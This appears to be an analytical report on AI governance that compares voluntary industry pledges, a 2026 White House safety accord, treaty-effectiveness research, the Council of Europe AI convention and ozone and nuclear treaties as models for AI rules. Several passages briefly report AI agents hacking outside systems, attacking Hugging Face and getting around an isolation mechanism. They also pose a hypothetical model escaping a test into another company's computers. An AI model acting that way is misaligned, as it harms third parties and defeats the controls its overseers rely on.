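Wildeford gives the older example of Google, which promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance after employees protested in 2018. Google withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition and the state of the world. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified, but a company that can withdraw a promise whenever it likes faces few immediate consequences for doing so.

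### Independent ratings

Some outside groups grade companies on their overall safety practice. The best known rating is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for much tighter limits on AI. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

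The order at the top is similar to the one Wang and colleagues found, which is some evidence that neither ranking is arbitrary. But both rankings favor companies that publish a lot, so they may be wrong in the same way. The panel also graded companies against its own view of what safety requires, so a company could keep every promise and still get a D because it had promised too little, or because nobody knows how to do what the panel asked for.

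### What the governments delivered

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and they have made some progress. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, had about 100 expert authors and the backing of more than 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments agreed on the project at the Bletchley summit, so the summit very likely led to the report. It is much less clear whether any developer has changed a model because of it.

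The AI safety institutes are weaker evidence that the summits changed what governments did. Britain had set up a taskforce to test frontier models months before the Bletchley summit, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a week beforehand that it would become a permanent institute. The United States announced its own institute during the summit, two days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. Neither government needed the declaration to do this, although a summit gives governments a reason to have something ready to announce. Canada announced funding for its institute before the Seoul summit and opened it six months afterwards. Several of these institutes later formed a network, which is easier to credit to the summits.

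Governments set a deadline for one of their pledges and missed it. At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks, with proposals to be discussed at the Paris summit nine months later. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds. Companies had the same nine months to write their frameworks, and most did. Their task was easier because each company could set its thresholds without the others' agreement.

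### The White House pact of September 2026

The US government returned to voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft had made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made self-regulation the official American response to an alarming run of safety failures. These included the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

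The accord has four parts, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, sets out in detail:

1. Companies should have "robust internal controls". These should track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether they behave as intended and stop them from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team should manage the controls.
3. An external auditor should verify that the controls work.
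4. An independent committee of the board should oversee the team, read the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes what they find.

Deutscher adds that the six companies had already introduced several of these practices. OpenAI, for instance, has had a board committee on safety since 2024. It also had an internal mechanism to isolate its models from the web, but disclosed in August that the model behind the Hugging Face attack had got around this mechanism. A company could therefore have complied with much of the accord before signing it and still have suffered the same breach.

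Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. A chief executive may feel bound by a promise made in person to a president, and this president has many informal ways to reward or punish a company. But the agreement then depends on how much he cares about it at the time.

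Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Under the accord, the public may never learn what the auditors found, even if the auditors are honest. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, answered that existing laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done, which is inadequate if the damage is a pandemic.

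The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

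These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In January, for example, anyone will be able to ask the six companies who their auditor is. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it then gave the auditor little access. It could also fail to convene its board committee and still keep its commitment, which is only to aim to do so.

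Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both described the accord as a start. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it leaves other questions unanswered. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

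### Pledges as a first draft of the law

The best defence of all these pledges is that voluntary practice comes first and law later. Wildeford argues that it is hard to write good rules for a technology that nobody understands well. As a warning, he cites the American law on environmental reviews, which sometimes take more than four or five years and have held up the clean energy projects that environmentalists want. If companies first try a safety practice voluntarily, legislators can see whether it works before they impose it on everyone. He says this happened in aviation, where standards that airlines adopted through their own associations later became the basis for federal rules.

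A pledge may also have legal effects before any new law exists. When an American court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. Once most frontier developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, a developer that skips the test and causes harm will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. Even a company that signed nothing therefore has a reason to follow the common practice. But if courts take industry practice as their standard, companies also have a collective reason to keep that standard low and their pledges vague.

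The White House commitments of 2023 fit the defenders' account in one respect, since the companies promised to follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks much like those the Seoul signatories had already written. But the pledges can't account for all AI regulation, because the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of them existed. In the United States, the move from pledges to federal law has stalled. Duball describes the September accord as a stopgap for legislation that Trump still opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. A pledge can even delay a law if politicians point to it as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

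Wildeford himself doubts that AI allows enough time for the usual sequence. Legislators normally learn from disasters. For example, a 1911 dam collapse in Pennsylvania killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. But a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody able to pass a law afterwards. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules. California's law came about sixteen months after the Seoul summit, which is quick for a legislature, but in that time OpenAI went from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

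## What legal force adds to an agreement

A company can rewrite its own safety framework at any time, and a government can drop a declaration almost as easily. A legally binding promise is harder to abandon, but most treaties carry no penalty for breaking them, and studies of what treaties achieve have often found little effect.

### From a signature to a legal duty

A state that has signed a treaty is bound only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. A state ratifies by depositing a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty's records, and entry into force usually requires a minimum number of ratifications. Until then, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 requires only that a signatory not defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join.

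Ratification is slow, but it involves people who were not at the summit. Ministries work out what the agreement will cost, and legislators may have to change national law before they approve it. A leader who cannot carry out the agreement is likely to find out at this stage.

Once a state ratifies an agreement, it binds later governments as well as the one that accepted it, and international law does not let them use domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. A later government can usually withdraw, but it has to do so openly and often has to wait. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared Russia. Their parliaments voted first, and each state then had to wait six months after giving notice. Under the treaty, a state that is at war when the six months run out stays a member until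 the war ends, so they had good reason to decide in peacetime.

Some treaties also let citizens challenge their government in a national court. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order that the Dutch state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least a quarter from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. An environmental group, Urgenda, had brought the case, and the judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch courts apply directly. Countries differ widely in whether their courts can do this. British courts cannot enforce a treaty until Parliament has written it into law, and American courts enforce some treaties directly but not others.

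A treaty can also help a government defend its regulations against legal challenges. When the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules before an international tribunal, Uruguay cited the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty and won in 2016. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the treaty as being of "paramount importance" in that defence. A state that made testing compulsory for frontier models might face a similar claim from a foreign developer, and a treaty requiring the tests would strengthen its defence.

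### Why most treaties carry no penalty

Ratification does not give anyone the power to punish a state that breaks an agreement. Trade agreements come closest, because members can withdraw benefits they have given each other. If one country breaks the rules to protect its steelmakers, its partners can seek permission to raise their own tariffs in return. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that human rights treaties involve no such exchange. When a government mistreats its own citizens, the other members have no matching benefit to withhold, so these treaties rely on reports, monitoring and individual complaints. Inspection matters so much in disarmament because every state has an interest in whether each of the others keeps its promise.

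Controlling frontier models is more like disarmament than trade. If one state lets a developer release a model that helps people make biological weapons, the others gain nothing by releasing one as well. They would have to retaliate in an unrelated area, such as by restricting trade or chip sales, and an AI treaty would provide for that only if its drafters wrote it in.

### A review of 224 studies

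The Canadian lawyer Steven Hoffman and his colleagues spent ten years pooling the quantitative research on whether treaties work, and published the result in 2022 as *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 evaluations, Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the evaluations gave enough detail to combine statistically, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

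The evaluations measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). A Z of about 2 or more is unlikely to come from chance alone. Z does not measure the size of the effect, since a tiny effect measured precisely can have the same Z as a large effect measured roughly.

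The team sorted the treaties into six fields: trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their drafters intended. In the other five fields, the combined results showed no measurable benefit. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. That could explain why a treaty does no good, but it is less clear how signing one would increase child labour. Some of the association may come from which countries joined and when.

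For the five disappointing fields, the team compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement, all features that negotiators can choose to include. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier defines it as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it, perhaps because members could already retaliate on their own.

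Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force, when the legal duties begin, found none. Hoffman concludes that treaties work more through the attention and social pressure around the negotiations than through law. But a government may change its conduct early because a binding duty is coming. If it passes the necessary law before it ratifies, a researcher who measures from ratification will find no change and wrongly conclude that the treaty had no effect.

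*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the review's published plan, lists policy field and enforcement among the main comparisons chosen in advance, so the researchers had less room to pick a pattern after seeing the data. But they could not assign enforcement at random. Governments may accept sanctions mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make the sanctions look more useful than they are. The 53 treaties are also a tiny share of the 250,000 or more in existence, and finding no significant effect does not show that there is none, particularly where few good studies exist. The most important limitation for AI is that the review compares having a treaty with not having one, so it cannot show whether the same promise would have done better or worse as a declaration.

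### Whether treaties change states or select them

States choose which treaties to join, which is a problem for many of the pooled studies, as it was for the earlier comparisons of members and non-members. Political scientists have debated this problem most thoroughly over Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as a shop paying a foreign supplier. IMF members choose when to accept it, and the Fund neither rewards them for doing so nor punishes them for refusing.

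Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were up to 27% less likely to restrict payments than states that had not, after she controlled for economic and political differences. She argued that governments accept this duty in order to reassure investors, who would think worse of them if they broke it.

Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the raw data, without controls, signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26%), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). But von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If healthy people avoid it because of the side effects, doctors can't learn much by comparing those who take it with those who don't.

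Von Stein then found that the share of states with restrictions began to fall steeply about four years before they signed, from 70% to 31%. During those four years, states were already behaving like those that had signed, because the IMF usually encouraged members to lift their restrictions before signing. Factors that are harder to observe, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets, could also lead it both to sign and to comply. Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for such factors and concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain states.

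Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments already inclined to comply and still improve their compliance. They also objected that von Stein's model depended on strong assumptions. When they compared signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. However, such matching can account only for differences that researchers have measured, and von Stein's argument was about unmeasured differences.

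Neither side can easily establish why restrictions fell before governments signed. Some governments may have lifted their restrictions for their own reasons and signed because doing so then required nothing more of them. Others may have lifted them to qualify, in which case Article VIII was already affecting their policy before they signed it.

Researchers similarly disagree about whether a legally binding target reduced sulphur pollution. Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, 21 European and North American states agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Every state that joined met the target, and several early studies gave the protocol part of the credit. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, objected that states had not ratified at random. After correcting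 for this, they found that members had cut their emissions substantially but that the protocol had made no discernible difference. More recent studies, which estimate what each country would have emitted without the protocol, have found that it did lead to sizeable reductions.

### The case for leaving a promise non-binding

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that governments often have good reasons to avoid binding law. They classify agreements by how strongly the text obliges states, how precise it is, and how far states delegate its interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. "Hard law" is high on all three, and "soft law" is weaker on at least one. A binding treaty with vague obligations and no court to interpret them is therefore soft law in their sense.

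Hard law makes promises more credible and spares states from renegotiating terms whenever a dispute arises. But it takes longer to agree, and states must give up some of their freedom to act. They are most reluctant to do so when they do not know how much the rule will burden them in ten years. Soft law, which is less binding, lets them start cooperating, learn what works and make the agreement more binding later.

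In *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), a collection of case studies, David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff argue that a non-binding promise can change conduct more than a binding one because governments are willing to promise more. Officials check every number in a text that will become law and accept only what they are sure they can deliver, whereas ministers may accept a non-binding target without knowing exactly how they will reach it.

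The states around the North Sea, for example, had two binding conventions from the early 1970s, one on dumping at sea and one on pollution from land, but the commissions that ran them moved slowly. In 1987, ministers at a conference in London made a non-binding pledge to cut the nitrogen and phosphorus reaching vulnerable parts of the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. They made a similar pledge about toxic substances in rivers. At later conferences they reviewed progress and made the list of substances more specific, so a minister who had done nothing could expect to be embarrassed in front of the others.

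The results were good but uneven. Most of the states cut phosphorus by about half, largely by treating sewage and changing detergents. Nitrogen fell much less because a lot of it comes from farms, which are harder to regulate and have powerful lobbies.

As with the treaties, governments might have done some of what they pledged for the North Sea anyway. Some of the states were already moving away from phosphates in detergents. In 1988 a toxic algal bloom and a virus that killed thousands of seals alarmed the public, which might have led governments to act without any pledge. The declarations probably brought action forward, but they succeeded partly because pledges became binding law, as when the European Community legislated on sewage and farm nitrates in 1991.

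The North Sea states were few, they shared a visible problem, and their ministers had to keep meeting each other. Few non-binding agreements have had these advantages. In 2010 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries that lack them. In *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, most informants in four high-income countries reported no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code, either after eleven months or after four years.

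### When each form does better

Whether a voluntary or a binding agreement is better depends partly on how quickly a danger is growing. Suppose the hypothetical states from earlier, whose developers test each new model for 14 days, can agree on either a voluntary promise of 28 days, starting immediately, or a binding duty of 20 days, starting after three years of negotiation and ratification. Half the states keep the voluntary promise in the first year, and a fifth of the remaining ones abandon it each year after that. All of them keep the binding duty.

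The voluntary promise adds an average of 7 days of testing in the first year, 5.6 in the second and 4.5 in the third, while the binding duty adds none in those years. From the fourth year on, the binding duty adds an average of 6 days a year, and the voluntary promise adds fewer each year. The binding duty's cumulative total does not overtake the voluntary promise's until the eighth year, when it reaches 30 days against 29. Eight years is longer than ChatGPT has existed. If compliance declined more slowly, the voluntary promise would stay ahead for longer.

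Averages can mislead when one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe. A promise that only half the states keep might then achieve very little, and a modest duty that everyone keeps would be better. Abbott and Snidal also recommend hard law where states gain a lot by cheating, or where a government wants to bind its successors. Both conditions apply to the race between the United States and China.

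A non-binding text suits states that want roughly the same thing but don't yet know how to achieve it. The Basel banking accord, for example, has no legal force, yet regulators in many countries adopted its rules because they wanted safer banks. Tests for frontier models change too quickly for a treaty that takes years to amend. It would make sense to limit the treaty to duties that will still be useful in ten years, such as reporting serious incidents and letting inspectors in, and to leave the details of the tests to a voluntary code. Governments could start using the code while parliaments were still debating the treaty.

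### The Council of Europe's AI convention

So far governments have concluded one binding international treaty devoted to AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Each member must make sure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must give people effective remedies when AI violates their rights and set up an independent body, with adequate powers and money, to oversee compliance. It must also have measures for managing risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

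Most of these duties give states a lot of discretion. Members "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country that thinks its existing laws are good enough can keep them unchanged. Members must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, they can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second.

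The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it when protecting its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in a member state, lawyers could have argued at length about whether that exception applied to an internal evaluation.

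Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group said the convention was not especially binding because of its opt-in design, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. He added that the security exemption would let Israel, a signatory, keep using AI to select targets in Gaza. His first criticism is slightly overstated, because every member must address the risks from private companies in some way. But another member would struggle to prove that a government's chosen measures were not "appropriate".

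The convention has no penalties. Each member must report on what it has done within two years of joining and periodically after that. Members meet to discuss problems and settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. A state can leave on little more than three months' notice. Hoffman's results suggest that this design is unpromising, because it has oversight and reporting but no enforcement.

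The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Switzerland was still discussing how to implement and ratify the convention in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). If the last ratification it needs arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

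The United States signed in the last months of the Biden presidency but has not ratified, so it has no duty to carry out the convention. The EU will apply it to private companies through its AI Act, which it passed before the convention opened for signature. For now, ratification adds little to what EU law already requires. It could matter if a future EU majority wanted to repeal large parts of the Act, because the EU would then have to replace them with something adequate or publicly leave the convention.

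The drafters called the text a "framework" and provided for further agreements on specific issues. That leaves room for a stricter protocol, like the one that made the ozone convention effective, but somebody would first have to propose one that deals with frontier models.

### Autonomous weapons after 13 years of talks

Governments have spent much longer discussing weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They began in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

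On 21 November 2026, the 128 states at a UN arms treaty review conference in Geneva agreed to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. Earlier that week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding text, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The conference produced no mandate for a treaty because those two countries opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

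The 98 states could write a binding treaty without the others. States frustrated with the same consensus rule did this for landmines in 1997, and members of the resulting treaty have since destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons without those three would mostly bind countries that are not leading the development of these weapons.

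Postponing the question of legal force kept the reluctant states in the negotiations, and the experts can use the two years to work out definitions that both a binding and a voluntary text would need. The delay also has a drawback if Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff are right that states can promise more than they are sure of delivering when they know a text will be voluntary. The states drafting this text know that every sentence could become law, so they may negotiate as cautiously as they would over a treaty and still end up with a declaration.

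## Protocols that turn a general promise into specific duties

A treaty can bind a government for decades without specifying what its officials must do. Governments have to spell out those duties, either in the treaty itself or in a later text. The ozone agreements show how much this matters, because largely the same governments wrote the vague Vienna Convention in 1985 and the exact Montreal Protocol in 1987.

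### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy this ozone. Governments responded in March 1985 with the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its members promised to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to harm the ozone layer and to cooperate on research. The convention did not limit any chemicals, and it mentioned CFCs only in an annex on what scientists should study. Its most useful part turned out to be the procedure for adding protocols.

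In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which listed eight chemicals: five CFCs and three halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers. From July 1989 a member could use no more CFCs a year than it had in 1986. From July 1993 the limit was 80% of that amount, and from July 1998 it was half. Halon use had to stop growing in 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years.

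The protocol also defined "use" exactly, as production plus imports minus exports, so a government couldn't meet its limit by closing a factory and buying the same gas abroad. Because some of the chemicals destroy more ozone than others, the protocol gave each one a weight. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, counted as 1, and CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, as 0.8. Suppose a country used 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Its baseline was 10,000 × 1 + 5,000 × 0.8 = 14,000, so a 50% cut left it with 7,000. It could halve its use of both chemicals, or it could give up CFC-113 and use 3,000 tonnes less of CFC-12. Either way, anyone with the figures could check whether it had met its limit.

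By 1988 scientists had strong evidence that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone losses, and a 50% cut was plainly too little. Members didn't have to negotiate a new treaty, because the protocol lets them tighten the limits on chemicals already on the list. They first try to agree on this "adjustment" unanimously. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide, and under the present rules it must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new limits take effect six months after the UN formally notifies members. They bind every member, even one that voted against them, and don't need to be ratified by national parliaments.

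Members used the procedure twice in the first five years:

| Cut in CFC use that developed countries had to reach, compared with 1986 | 1995 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol of 1987 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| After the 1990 adjustment | 50% | 85% | 100% |
| After the 1992 adjustment | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The 1992 version of the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to end nearly all CFC use by the start of 1996, two and a half years before the original deadline for halving it.

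The protocol requires members to review its limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. One panel covers the atmosphere, another the effects on health and nature, and a third the technology and its cost. The technology panel draws heavily on engineers from the industries that used the chemicals, who could tell a minister whether a factory needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. It also advises on exemptions, such as the one that let asthma inhalers keep using CFCs for years after 1996 because patients didn't yet have good replacements.

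Members of the Montreal Protocol can use adjustments only for chemicals already on its list. To add a new one, they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They have adopted five amendments, most recently in 2016 to cover HFCs. These chemicals replaced CFCs in many products and don't damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The US Senate did not approve the 2016 amendment until 2022.

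An AI treaty could copy this division by putting the tests and danger thresholds in an annex that members can adjust, and requiring ratification only for new kinds of duty. The arrangement would be faster to update than a treaty and firmer than a voluntary code. However, parliaments would be agreeing in advance to limits they had not seen. American senators accepted this for refrigerants, but would probably be much more reluctant to do so for the country's most valuable companies.

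### What happened to the chemicals

World CFC use fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 tonnes in 2001, according to the UN Environment Programme. Production fell by about the same amount, since imports and exports cancel out in the world total. Developing countries ended almost all their CFC use by 2010. Members have now phased out nearly 99% of all the banned chemicals combined. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

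Some of the cuts in CFC use would have happened without the protocol. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries cut their use in the late 1980s by more than the protocol then required, because it suited them. Downs and colleagues, who count the protocol as shallow, take a similar view. But voluntary action explains the first 30% of the cuts better than the last 30%, because companies give up the easiest uses first. It is hard to see why all of them would have abandoned the remaining profitable uses by the same date without a rule.

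The effect of the exact wording is harder to judge. Governments that already intend to act don't mind committing to a number, so a precise text may partly reflect their willingness rather than cause it. The protocol also restricted trade with non-members and paid developing countries' costs, which may also have contributed. The adjustments are better evidence for the design itself, because the limits became far stricter in five years while the members, chemicals and institutions stayed much the same. This would have been harder under the Vienna Convention alone, because it called for "appropriate measures" without setting specific limits that members could tighten.

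### Why ozone was an easier case than AI

The Montreal Protocol's 1987 listing of CFC-12 was still accurate in 1996 because the chemical had not changed. Drafters of an AI agreement would have to identify dangerous models by measures such as the computing power used to train them or their test scores. Computing power becomes a poor guide once developers can build equally capable models with less of it, and a test is of little use once every new model passes it. An AI annex would therefore need adjusting far more often than every four years.

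Economic conditions also made CFCs easier to limit than frontier AI. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont came to support international limits in 1986, and it had a good chance of selling the replacements. So far, no one has found a safer product that a frontier AI developer could sell to the same customers at a higher price if it held back a model.

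In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs to protect the ozone layer would bring Americans benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, worth many times the cost. The cuts were therefore worthwhile for the United States even if no other country made them, whereas in the earlier example of 20 states, restraint gave a state a benefit of only 3 for a cost of 10. The United States had no reason to free ride, and it became one of the strongest advocates of limits on CFCs. However, it is the main opponent of limits on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

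Ozone loss is also gradual, so a country that cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 40% instead of the required 50% still achieved most of the benefit. The same isn't true of AI if a single reckless developer could cause the whole disaster.

Incident reporting is a more realistic starting point for an AI agreement than the ozone schedule of steadily deeper cuts, because a government can report an accident without slowing its developers down.

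### What a protocol has to specify

In the September Call, leaders asked governments to share reports of serious AI incidents. Suppose a developer phones an official in one of the signatory countries at 3 a.m. on a Saturday to say that a model has got out of a test and into another company's computers. To do what her prime minister signed up to, the official needs answers to seven questions.

1. Trigger: is this serious enough to report? If nobody has defined "serious", she can decide it isn't, and on a Saturday morning she probably will.
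2. Who must act: is it her job, the cyber security agency's or the developer's? If it could be anyone's, each may assume that another has made the call.
3. Deadline: does she have an hour or until the annual report? She also needs to know when the clock starts. If it starts when the facts are confirmed, slow confirmation buys time.
4. Content: what does she have to say? With no list, she may send a sentence too vague to help anyone, or so much technical detail that it teaches others how to repeat the attack.
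5. Recipient: which office does she contact, and will anyone answer at that hour?
6. What follows: does the other side only acknowledge the message, or does it check its own systems and report back?
7. Updating: who changes the definition when next year's incidents look different?

Under the Montreal Protocol, duties take effect on set dates, and every member must meet them and send annual figures for the listed chemicals to a secretariat. A meeting of the members deals with any member that falls short, and adjustments keep the limits current. Accident reporting is different because nobody knows in advance when the duty will arise, so a nuclear treaty from the same period is a closer model for it.

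### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had set off radiation alarms that morning. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force that October.

Chatham House, the London research institute, cites Chernobyl as evidence that international rules usually follow a visible failure and seldom come from foresight alone. It adds that a crisis tends to produce rules, but that their quality depends on the preparation beforehand. The ozone agreements only partly fit this pattern, because governments concluded the Vienna Convention before the Antarctic findings were published but set no limits until afterwards.

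Under the nuclear convention, the duty to notify begins when an accident causes, or may cause, a release of radioactive material across a border that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The state whose facility it was, or whose company ran it, must notify the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith", wherever the accident happened. It must send eight kinds of information, including the time and place, the likely cause, the size of the release, the weather forecast and any measures to protect the public. It must also send updates and answer requests for more information. Each member names a contact point that must be available at all times, and the IAEA passes warnings on to other states.

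The convention also has gaps. It requires states to give notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. The state that had the accident judges whether the consequences abroad are significant, although it has the most reason to say they aren't. States need not report a near miss that releases nothing, even if other countries run the same type of reactor and could learn from it. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and the convention has no penalties for breaking its rules.

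These gaps mattered in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced the likely source to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no country notified the others of an accident. The doses in the rest of Europe were far too small to hurt anyone, so even a government that knew the source could have argued that the release wasn't significant enough to require a report.

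The IAEA has filled in some of the detail without amending the treaty. It publishes a manual on how to send and handle alerts, updates it from time to time, and runs exercises to test whether the contact points respond. Drafters of an AI protocol could copy this with little effort. An exercise would show within a day whether officials in Washington and Beijing answer an alert.

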